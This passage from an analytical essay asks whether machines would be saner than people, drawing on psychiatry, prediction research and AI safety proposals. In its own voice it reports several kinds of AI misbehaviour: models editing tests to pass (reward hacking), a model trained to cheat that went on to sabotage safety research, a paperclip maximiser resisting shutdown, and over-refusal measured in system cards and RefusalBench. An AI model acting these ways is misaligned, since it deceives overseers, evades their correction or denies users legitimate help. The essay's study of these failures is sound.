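It is therefore debatable whether reward hacking counts as irrational. A salesman on commission who sells people insurance they don't need serves his own goals but fails his customers. A program that only pursues its score is in the same position. Its behaviour is irrational only if it defeats some other goal the program has, as when a model sets out to repair some code and ends up altering the test that checks the repair. An observer who sees only the altered test may be unable to tell whether the model was trying to repair the code or only pursuing its score.

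The case that machines would be irrational is stronger when a machine takes control of its own reward signal. In the 1950s, Olds and Milner found that animals would work to receive electrical stimulation at certain sites in their brains, even if they had to give up many other rewards. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, expect that a learning program could become addicted in a similar way, by repeatedly collecting high rewards from actions that work against its long-term objectives.

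Suppose a program normally earns a reward of 1 for doing its job, and discovers that it can write 1,000 into the part of its memory that stores the reward. Under the ordinary learning rule, its estimate of the value of doing so will climb towards 1,000, and it will tend to neglect the job. If it could write to the error signal instead, the estimate would grow without limit, as it does for Redish's drug user. Both cases require a program that can alter its own reward system and happens to try it. Engineers can make that harder, but nobody can redesign the human brain so that cocaine doesn't affect it.

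### Shortcuts that sometimes fail

Even a machine with the right goal and an accurate score has to decide how long to think. In an approach psychologists call resource-rational analysis, Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths propose judging a mind by how well it uses the time and computing power it has, since no real mind can do every calculation. Samuel Gershman and colleagues make a similar case for both brains and machines under the name "computational rationality".

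A program could plan a van's deliveries by checking every possible order of stops. With 10 stops there are about 3.6 million orders, which a computer checking a billion a second would get through almost instantly. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 quintillion, and the same computer would need 77 years. A sensibly designed program would use a shortcut, such as always sending the van to the nearest unvisited stop. That usually gives a reasonable route, but sometimes it leaves one distant address until last and sends the van back across the city.

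Using the shortcut was a good decision, because waiting for the perfect route would have meant delivering nothing. However, someone who saw only that last journey might say the program irrationally favored nearby addresses.

This argument gives good reason to expect machines to make systematic mistakes, but less reason to expect them to make ours. A program with an almost perfect memory doesn't need shortcuts that save memory. The argument also covers only mistakes that are worth making. It does not explain why a mind would keep using a shortcut after learning that it had stopped working, which is closer to what happens in a phobia or a compulsion.

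### Human failings learned from text

A language model might acquire human irrationality more directly, by learning to predict what people write. People write about giving up too early, panicking before exams and blaming their tools. A model that did not expect this behaviour would be bad at predicting novels, diaries and internet forums. Training therefore rewards the model for representing human weaknesses accurately, and it can use that knowledge when it writes as the Assistant.

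According to Marks and colleagues, this explains why assistants sometimes behave as if they had human bodies and human excuses. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's model o3, which had no laptop or hands, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake when copying a number from the screen by hand.

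Rewards don't explain some of this behaviour well. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly encourage it to express distress. Outbursts like Gemini's panic while playing Pokémon also seem to make models worse at their tasks, so learning from rewards alone should have discouraged them. Imitation explains the outbursts more easily, because a person who kept failing at the same task might also become upset.

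In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. This fits the idea that models use general knowledge of emotions, not just stock emotional phrases.

A model may also infer a whole character from a single fault. Anthropic found that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model treated the cheating as evidence of what sort of person the Assistant was, and a person who cheats may be malicious in other ways. When the researchers asked for the cheating during training, the model no longer expressed that desire, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence of someone's character.

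Human writing includes stories about imaginary machines, so a machine that learns from it could acquire an odd fixation from those stories. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged that particular goal.

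### How far later training can remove these habits

If a model learned its outbursts from text, further training might be able to remove them. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (*Gemma Needs Help*, 2026) compared Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo before and after developers trained them to be assistants. All three model families had learned from human text, and before the assistant training they were about equally likely to express distress. That training made Gemma considerably more likely to express distress, and Qwen and OLMo less likely.

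Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on just 280 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In their tests, the share of its responses showing strong frustration fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with no loss of ability. They still think it would be much better to change the earlier training, because their fix came after the problem had formed.

We can't tell from the size of the improvement whether the tendency is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it. Marks and colleagues warn that a model trained to seem emotionless might infer that the Assistant is a character who has emotions and lies about them, and might then lie about other things too. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by checking whether training a model to be calm makes it less honest.

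Heavier reinforcement learning could also make models less human. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to copy, so any habits they have must come from the rules and the rewards. Language models start from human text, but as developers add more later training, rewards may shape more of their behaviour. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign in 2025 that the persona account was becoming less useful, although developers scaled up later training substantially that year. If that changes, models could lose some human failings and acquire more of the habits that come from badly chosen rewards. According to a separate proposal, the hot mess theory, more intelligent systems behave less coherently, in which case many of their failures would not be habits.

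### Machine failures as mental disorders

Some researchers have proposed describing machine failures as mental disorders. Hutan Ashrafian asked in 2017 whether artificial intelligences could suffer from mental illness. As Behzadan and colleagues summarise it, his argument uses the philosophical idea of a zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but may have no consciousness. If a robot could act just as a person does, it could also act as a disturbed person does. The argument holds, but only for a robot that already behaves like a human being.

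Behzadan and colleagues propose studying faults in learning programs as if they were mental disorders. They suggest that a program which meets extremely bad outcomes while exploring might develop something like depression or post-traumatic stress. They want engineers to compile a catalogue of machine disorders, with diagnostic criteria for each, modelled on the manual that American psychiatrists use. An engineer could then treat a faulty program by retraining it in controlled conditions, which they compare to behavioural therapy, or by adjusting its reward signals, which they compare to medication. They think this may be better than resetting the program, which would also erase the useful things it had learned. Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) offers a catalogue of this general kind.

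A catalogue can help engineers notice that two failures look alike, but a label does not explain either of them. Suppose a program repeats a search because it fails to record having done it. Calling the program obsessive-compulsive would not help an engineer find the fault, and it might suggest treating an anxiety the program doesn't have. Behzadan and colleagues also use the word "disorder" very broadly, for any behaviour that harms the machine, its surroundings or society, which would include a program that does exactly what a malicious owner wants.

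In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) similarly object that when models produce anxious text or gamble like addicts in experiments, their behaviour does not necessarily reveal the process behind it. They propose looking for that process with a theory from psychology that treats a disorder as a network of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness back to guilt.

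To look for such loops in language models, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity corresponding to twelve symptoms of depression and mania. They then had each model answer the same 30 questions 50 times. When answering a question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially strengthened one symptom. Related symptoms also became stronger, and many stayed strong after the researchers stopped. Symptoms of depression mostly activated one another, as did symptoms of mania.

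A simpler explanation is that a model that reads its own gloomy answers will write more of them, because that is how gloomy documents usually continue. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, along with the idea that the model is acting out a persona, and argue that the alternatives either fit the data less well than their own account or are compatible with it. Unlike a label, their account at least leads to a prediction. If linked symptoms sustain one another, telling a model to respond normally should work less well when several are active than when only one is.

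## The view that focused machines would be the most reliable

The case for focused machines starts with almost a century of research comparing experts with simple formulas that predict one thing about a person, such as whether a prisoner will break the terms of parole. The formulas usually do at least as well as the experts. More recent proposals are meant to make far more capable machines similarly dependable by limiting their tasks, goals or power to act.

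### Simple formulas against expert judgement

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the earliest comparison of the two to a study that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. A sociologist named Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every offender.

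The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in his head, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study, once a later critic had corrected the statistics in one of them.

Grove later led a much larger search, covering studies of health and human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. His team found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A clear difference was roughly that between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues,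 2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent.

The comparison favoured the experts, who always had at least as much information as the formula and had more in most of the studies. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but the 8 exceptions had no subject or type of expert in common.

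### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

Even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. Dawes put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college on a common scale and added them up. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19, although Dawes could check these for just 23 of the 111 students.

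Dawes also applied the method to marriage, using the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In a group of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love, while 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, calls the theory "absurdly simple" but notes that small follow-up studies supported it.

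Researchers have explained such results by pointing out that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while an expert may judge them differently when tired or after seeing an unusually strong applicant. Aegisdottir (2006) notes that statistical predictions are potentially completely reproducible, while clinical ones are harder to reproduce.

To test this explanation, researchers built a formula that copied the expert. They worked out how much weight the expert seemed to give each fact on average, then applied those weights to every case. The formula usually predicted better than the expert. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction, so that good grades, for example, always helped an applicant. They made 10,000 random formulas for each of five studies. The table shows the average correlation between the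 predictions and the truth.

| What people were predicting | Experts or other judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
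| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as the ones that copied the judges, so the judges' sense of which facts mattered most does not explain why the copies did well. Much of the improvement probably came from consistency. Suppose a judge's underlying policy has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and passing moods and distractions add as much variation to his answers as the policy does. His answers will have a correlation of 0.50/√2, or about 0.35, with the outcome. The drop from 0.50 to 0.35 is close to the gap in the Illinois study, but some of the real gap may have come from hunches that the judges applied consistently and wrongly.

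A formula can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it counts good grades against an applicant. People still have to choose the facts it uses. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded predicted survival. Kuncel (2013) likewise concludes from earlier reviews that people gather information well but are less good at combining it.

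The formulas were also far from accurate. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23 per cent of the variation in the professors' ratings. The formulas show that a narrow procedure can be more dependable than a general-purpose mind, but they are dependable because their arithmetic is fixed, and a machine with only one job need not work that way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that only assessed graduate applicants might still rate the same applicant differently on different days.

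### The broken leg

Meehl described the main weakness of formulas in his 1954 book. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would now ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

Dawes, Meehl and David Faust reported in 1989 that experts who can overrule the formula for reasons like this tend to see too many exceptions, and would do better to follow it every time. Most of the facts that strike an expert as decisive, such as an applicant's firm handshake, are weaker evidence than a broken leg.

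A focused machine has the same difficulty. It will sometimes miss a fact that matters if it considers only a few, but if it considers everything, it may start finding false exceptions, as the experts did. Most of the designs below try to avoid this choice by keeping the machine's knowledge broad and narrowing something else.

### Tools that advise but do not act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting a machine's power to act. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals of its own. He thought developers could build tools instead. An agent works out which action would best achieve an aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives.

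His example was Google Maps. As GreaterWrong's *Tool AI* explains, the program uses complex methods to plan a route but leaves the driving to the user. A driver who sees that the route crosses a bridge that closed last week can go another way. The program will keep making this mistake until someone updates the map, but it has done no damage. A tool is therefore more reliable in the sense that its failures do less harm, even if they are just as frequent.

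This protection depends on the user's ability to judge the answer. Checking a route is easy because the driver knows roughly where the destination is. Someone who asks a tool to design a drug may have no idea whether the design is any good, and could accept a dangerous one or reject a safe one. The 1989 findings on experts who overruled formulas suggest that human review can make the results less consistent.

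Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group Karnofsky was criticising, replied that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists some ways in which a system that only answers questions could go wrong. It might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, for example, or influence the world so that events became easier to predict. Google Maps has no reason to do either, because it doesn't plan how to improve its own record. The worry applies to a system that has learned to seek a high score for its answers and can predict how people will react to them. Persuasive advice would then give it some power to act. (Gwern's main argument is economic: he thinks agents will be more useful than tools, so people will build them.)

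### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a model he calls comprehensive AI services. People would have a large collection of systems, each providing a specific service such as translating documents or designing circuits, rather than one machine that can do everything. Some of these systems would develop new services.

In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. If machines can automate those tasks, they can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one. Together, these services could do as much as a general agent, although no single system would have to be one.

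Drexler thinks a service can know a lot about the world and still have a narrow task. His main example is translation, which a translator does better with more knowledge of the world. A system might need to know a lot about medicine to translate a hospital letter correctly, but its task still ends when it delivers the translation. This partly answers the broken-leg problem, because the system can use an unusual fact without having a wider job.

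He argues that focused machines would be reliable because strong optimisation also constrains a system. If developers train a translation program to be as accurate as possible while using as little computing power as possible, training will tend to remove anything that does not help it translate. The program then has less room for unrelated abilities than one left to explore freely.

Services can also check one another. Suppose a job passes through ten services, each of which is right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the whole job succeeds 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90 per cent. If a checker after each service caught nine out of ten mistakes and had them corrected, each step would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the whole job would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The improvement would be much smaller if the services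 and checkers tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if developers built them all from one language model.

Drexler accepts that his model has many risks. Criminals could use the services, companies could offer addictive ones, and people could use the services to build the dangerous agents he wants to avoid. He also says that researchers need to study how to stop services from behaving like an agent when they work together. For instance, a company might connect planning, purchasing and email services and end up with a system that pursues a goal although none of its parts does.

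Language models have since made it easy to get many services from one program. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler's later update, applies his earlier account to language models and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. It therefore allows for a broad model with a bounded task, but such a model will have many abilities that the task does not need.

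### A machine that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, wants to remove the machine's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions but would not try to make anything happen. One of its two main parts would produce theories that might explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

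Scientist AI would have very broad knowledge, but its designers would narrow its goals and its power to act. They would also avoid giving it memories that last between questions and could support a plan of its own. Without a preferred outcome, it should have no reason to slant its answers.

The design also addresses the worry that machines pick up human failings from text. Suppose someone writes on a forum that a certain diet cures diabetes. An ordinary language model learns to predict such sentences and may repeat the claim. Scientist AI would treat the post as evidence that someone made the claim, and look for the best explanation of why they did. The diet may work, but the writer may also be mistaken or selling a recipe book. Similarly, a diary full of panic would teach the system that people panic, without leading it to write in a panic itself.

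Considering several theories should also make the system less overconfident. Suppose someone asks how likely a new chemical process is to cause an explosion. Under the theory that the system considers 90 per cent likely to be right, the risk is 1 per cent. Under another theory, which has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the risk is 60 per cent. The combined risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or about 7 per cent. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1 per cent. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such estimates to supervise other AI systems, by blocking any action whose chance of causing harm is above a set limit.

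The 2025 paper is a proposal, and it is not clear how well anyone could build the system. Considering every plausible theory is impossible in practice, so a real version would need shortcuts, which can fail in systematic ways. The system's predictions could also change the outcomes they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will collapse causes customers to withdraw their money. A user could also make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having another program carry out the answers.

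### When a single goal is the danger

A mind can also be dangerous because it has only one purpose. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paper clips, and it would eventually use the whole Earth as raw material. The machine is rational and perfectly consistent, because everything it does serves its goal.

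This is a serious objection to the idea that fewer competing drives make a mind more reliable. Tooby's terror was unhelpful halfway up a cliff, but the same fear stops people from walking too close to the edge. Human drives often restrain one another. Someone who wants to be rich usually also wants friends and sleep, which limits what he will do for money, while the machine has no competing drives to restrain it.

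Limiting the goal to a fixed number might not help. Bostrom points out that a machine told to make a million paper clips could never be completely certain that it had made them. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, counting them again might make it 99.99 per cent sure. Since it has no other goal, that small gain would justify building a warehouse full of counting machines.

Drexler replies that a capable system could also have other kinds of goals. A bounded task limits the time and resources a system may use as well as the result it should produce. A program with five minutes to translate a letter gains nothing from surviving until next week, or from trying to take over a power station, which it could not do in time. Drexler accepts that many goals would lead a machine to seek resources and protect itself, but denies that all goals would.

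A commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, makes a similar point about Google Maps. Its goal, if it has one, is to put the right route on the screen, and it is "hugely 'indifferent'" to everything else. But the paper-clip machine is also indifferent to everything except paper clips. Google Maps is safer because it can finish its job with a few seconds of computing, and extra resources would add almost nothing.

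Drexler's reply succeeds if the machine really has the bounded goal. But developers of learning systems cannot write a goal directly into them. Because of reward hacking, a program trained to resolve customer complaints may learn only to close them. Limits on its time and access would still reduce the harm, because a program that stops after each complaint cannot do much before somebody notices. Those limits have to hold even if the program tries to get around them.

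### Skill, goal and character

A machine can be focused in three ways, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

A machine is narrow in skill if it can do only one kind of task. Burgess's count, for example, could only predict parole results. Narrow skill makes testing easier, because engineers can try most of the situations the machine will meet.

A machine has a narrow goal if it aims at one limited result, even if it could do much else. For example, a brilliant translator that stops when the letter is finished has broad skills but a narrow goal. A narrow goal should prevent conflicts like the one on Tooby's cliff. But the goal must be limited as well as single, because the paper-clip machine also has only one goal.

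A machine is fixed in character if its attitudes and manner stay the same from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that is always patient and honest may still discuss anything from tax to heartbreak. A fixed character helps people predict how the machine will handle a new kind of request, but it does not make the machine good at the task.

Narrowing one of these can even disturb another. Fine-tuning a model on a small range of tasks sometimes changes its character well beyond those tasks, as happened when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat at coding. Giving a general model a single job may also change less than it seems to. If a bank tells a language model to answer only questions about bills, the model keeps its other skills and may well write a poem for a customer who asks for one.

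## Are phobias, addictions and mental illness by-products of evolution?

The argument that machines would be saner than people starts from the claim that evolution gave people their irrational behaviours. Evolutionary psychiatrists agree that evolution left people vulnerable to phobias, addictions and mental illness, but they disagree about how. The disagreement matters because some of their explanations would also apply to machines.

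### Five explanations

A disorder could be a by-product of something useful. For example, learning about a danger from a single bad experience can save an animal's life, but the same ability could leave someone terrified of lifts after being stuck in one for an hour. A machine would avoid this disorder only if it also lacked the useful ability.

A disorder could also be a useful defence that misfires. Coughing clears the lungs, but people sometimes cough when there is nothing to clear. A machine that has to protect itself or its users will need defences, and those could misfire too.

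According to the mismatch explanation, the trait did little harm until people's surroundings changed. For a machine that learns, the training examples play the role of those earlier surroundings. A self-driving car trained in California might do something dangerous in its first snowstorm.

Another possible cause is harmful mutation. Cells make mistakes when they copy genes, and natural selection takes many generations to remove the mistakes. Software has an advantage because a computer can copy a program exactly and check the copy.

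Some disorders may come from ordinary learning. A child bitten by a dog may fear dogs for life. Her fear comes from the bite, though evolution gave her the ability to learn from it. Any machine that learns from experience could learn a bad lesson in the same way.

Of these explanations, only mutation gives a clear reason to expect machines to be free of a disorder.

### Phobias

About 12 per cent of people in Western countries have a specific phobia at some point in their lives, according to Randolph Nesse's *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022). Nesse is a psychiatrist who treated anxiety full-time for a decade and helped to found evolutionary medicine. These phobias often don't match the danger. *Specificity of spiders among fear- and disgust-eliciting arthropods* estimates that between 2.7 and 6.1 per cent of people have a spider phobia, although only about 0.5 per cent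 of spider species are a real threat. Far fewer people have a phobia of cars, which are much more dangerous.

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution had prepared people to learn some fears more easily than others, a theory called preparedness. *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* summarises it as the idea that people quickly learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors, and are slow to lose the fear. Most people with simple phobias cannot remember a bad experience with the thing they fear, though the older conditioning theory held that such experiences caused the fear. Most of Nesse's patients with snake phobias had never met a snake in the wild.

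Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested preparedness in rhesus monkeys in experiments published in 1989 and 1990. They showed some laboratory-raised monkeys a film of another monkey reacting with terror to a snake, and showed others a version edited so that the same terror seemed to be a reaction to flowers. The monkeys who watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those who watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. Nesse notes that laboratory-raised monkeys will happily reach across a toy snake for a piece of banana until they see a film like the snake version, and that a single viewing can create a lasting fear.

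If monkeys learned all fears equally easily, both films should have worked. The monkeys therefore had some bias towards learning to fear snakes, and they can't have got it from experience. However, the experiment doesn't show that the same bias causes phobias in people.

Studies of humans are less clear. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, young infants' pupils widened more when they saw spiders and snakes. This suggests arousal that starts before much learning could have taken place, although an infant's pupils can also widen from interest. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes an experiment in which a small image appeared unexpectedly while people were busy with another task. Of those shown a spider, 53 per cent noticed and identified it, compared with 10 per cent of those shown a housefly. But the paper calls the overall results for spiders mixed, while several lines of evidence support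 evolved ways of detecting snakes.

*Understanding animal fears* offers a rival explanation for why people fear some animals more than others. It found that very few people had had a bad experience with any animal they feared, which fits preparedness. But the best predictors of fear were how unpredictable and how uncontrollable an animal seemed. Ratings of unpredictability accounted for 98 per cent of the differences in how much people feared the various animals, and ratings of uncontrollability for 94 per cent. These figures are correlations, and people may call spiders unpredictable because they already fear them. If the explanation is right, though, it would also apply to machines. A robot that avoided anything it could not predict would avoid cats more than parked cars, even without an evolved fear of cats.

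Even if preparedness explains why people fear snakes more than flowers, it does not explain why only one of two sisters has a phobia. Nesse thinks the main reason is chance. Genes and experiences vary, so some people end up with far too much anxiety and others with far too little. He calls too little anxiety hypophobia and thinks it is at least as serious as too much, but people who have it don't go to a doctor about it. He insists that phobias are genuine disorders that natural selection did not favour. It favoured the ability to learn fears, and a phobia is an extreme case of that ability, so phobias are by-products in the strict sense.

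Ordinary learning plays a part in some phobias. One of Nesse's patients had a phobia of snakes. When she was a girl, her father chopped up a snake, put the pieces in a jar and made her hold the jar between her legs for the rest of a car journey. An hour of exposure therapy cured her. In this treatment, a patient stays close to the feared thing until the fear starts to fade.

A machine that learned from scratch would have no reason to fear snakes in particular. But it could still overreact to something after one bad experience, if its designers had made it learn quickly from serious mistakes.

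### The smoke-detector principle

Many people feel fear when there is no danger. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares fear to a smoke detector, whose false alarms over burnt toast are annoying but much less serious than a failure to sound during a fire. In his example, an animal hears a noise that may have come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so if running away gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. This explanation is closely related to the error management effects that Haselton and colleagues describe.

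Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of the animal's responses will be false alarms. That figure is exact only for noises with a 1 per cent chance of coming from a lion. The animal will also run from noises that are more likely to be a lion, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower, but they can still easily outnumber real ones.

Suppose the animal hears 100 noises. Ninety of them have a 2 per cent chance of being a lion, and the other 10 have a 50 per cent chance. A nervous animal runs from all of them, which uses 10,000 calories. On average about 7 of the noises are lions, so about 93 of its runs are false alarms.

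A calmer animal runs only from the 10 noises that have an even chance of being a lion. It judges about 93 of the 100 noises correctly, but on average 1.8 of the 90 it ignores are lions. It can expect to lose 1,000 calories to running and 18,000 to attacks, nearly twice the nervous animal's total. Its decisions are therefore worse, even though its guesses about lions are more accurate.

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse had given a more general rule that also covers partly effective defences. A defence is worth using if it does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. If running away only halved the harm from a lion, the animal should run only when the chance of a lion was above 2 per cent.

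The principle explains why healthy people have false alarms, but panic disorder is worse. Nesse describes it as a crippling disease in which the alarm sets itself off. Someone who has had one panic attack may start checking for a rapid heartbeat. Sooner or later he notices one and becomes frightened, which makes his heart beat faster and frightens him more. A doctor can start this cycle by telling him to come straight back if the symptoms return.

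This cycle doesn't require an evolutionary past. Imagine a program that monitors a server for overload and runs tests whenever the server slows down. If the tests slow the server further, the program will run more of them and may eventually bring the server to a halt.

### False alarms in language models

Developers of language models also face two kinds of mistake, one worse than the other. A model that refuses a harmless request annoys the user, who may go elsewhere, but a model that helps someone make a weapon may get people killed. We would therefore expect a model trained under these conditions to refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill".

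Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. It tests each model once without added instructions, as programmers can use it, and once on its public website, where the model receives written instructions, some of them about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the results for four recent models. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that the graders considered unsafe, converted from the figures in the *System Card*.

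| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, without instructions | The same, on the website | Refusals of harmless requests, without instructions | The same, on the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

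With the website's instructions, every model gave fewer unsafe answers and refused more harmless requests, as we would expect if the instructions made the alarm more sensitive. The comparison is clearest for Fable 5.1, because it reasons before answering in both settings, while some of the other models can also answer without reasoning. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict, and many of the answers they counted as unsafe discouraged the user from doing anything harmful.

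The over-refusal rates are very low, as they were in 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gave 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. (Anthropic updates its tests, so the figures don't show a reliable trend.) But even a low rate can make false alarms more common than real ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests to Fable 5.1 is harmful and the website figures apply to all requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the model would handle 99 or 100 harmful ones safely and refuse about 340 harmless ones. If it handled the harmful ones by refusing, more than three quarters of its refusals would be false alarms.

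Refusals are more common in some other tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted refusals among 100,000 real user requests to chatbots. Beam refused 2.3 per cent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 per cent. Some of the requests may have been harmful, so not every refusal was necessarily a mistake.

Anthropic's figures also leave out the separate filters, called classifiers, that it places around its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says these filters block searches for security flaws in compiled programs, which have been translated into the form a computer runs. Some people do this for innocent reasons, but attackers do it more often. For Fable 5.1, which is better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work.

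Nesse points out that an animal with better information can have fewer false alarms without moving the threshold or putting itself in more danger. If it can smell whether a lion is nearby, it no longer needs to run from every noise. The same applies to a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured the two things separately. They wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins. The requests in each set had the same form, but one concerned an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a dangerous germ, and one a toxin or a protein from an even more dangerous germ. They put each request to each of 19 models five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

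They also subtracted each model's refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from its rate for the most dangerous group. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the most dangerous requests. These scores need careful interpretation, because even the requests about toxins described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always right.

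Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts. These models are closer to the people Nesse describes who have too little fear. They rarely refuse anyone, which is the only reason they never annoy researchers with needless refusals.

A refusal that follows from a sensible threshold is no more irrational than running from a noise in the grass. It is a mistake if the threshold doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does, or if the system ignores information that shows the request is harmless.

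Separate filters can produce something that looks more like a phobia. Reasoning does little for a person afraid of spiders because, as Nesse explains, an old, fast pathway in the brain can set off fear without much information from the higher centres. Similarly, a filter might block a model's answer even when the model has judged the request harmless. Weidener and colleagues think something like this explains the high refusal rates they found for Anthropic's models. Almost all the refusals gave the same reason, which suggests standard responses from the surrounding system rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. If so, engineers have built the kind of kluge that Marcus attributes to evolution.

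Engineers can change such a system more easily than a therapist can change a patient. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that gives a model a higher reward for answering harmless requests helpfully and for not refusing them. By contrast, Nesse thinks exposure therapy leaves the fear in place and creates new impulses that hold it back.

### Addiction

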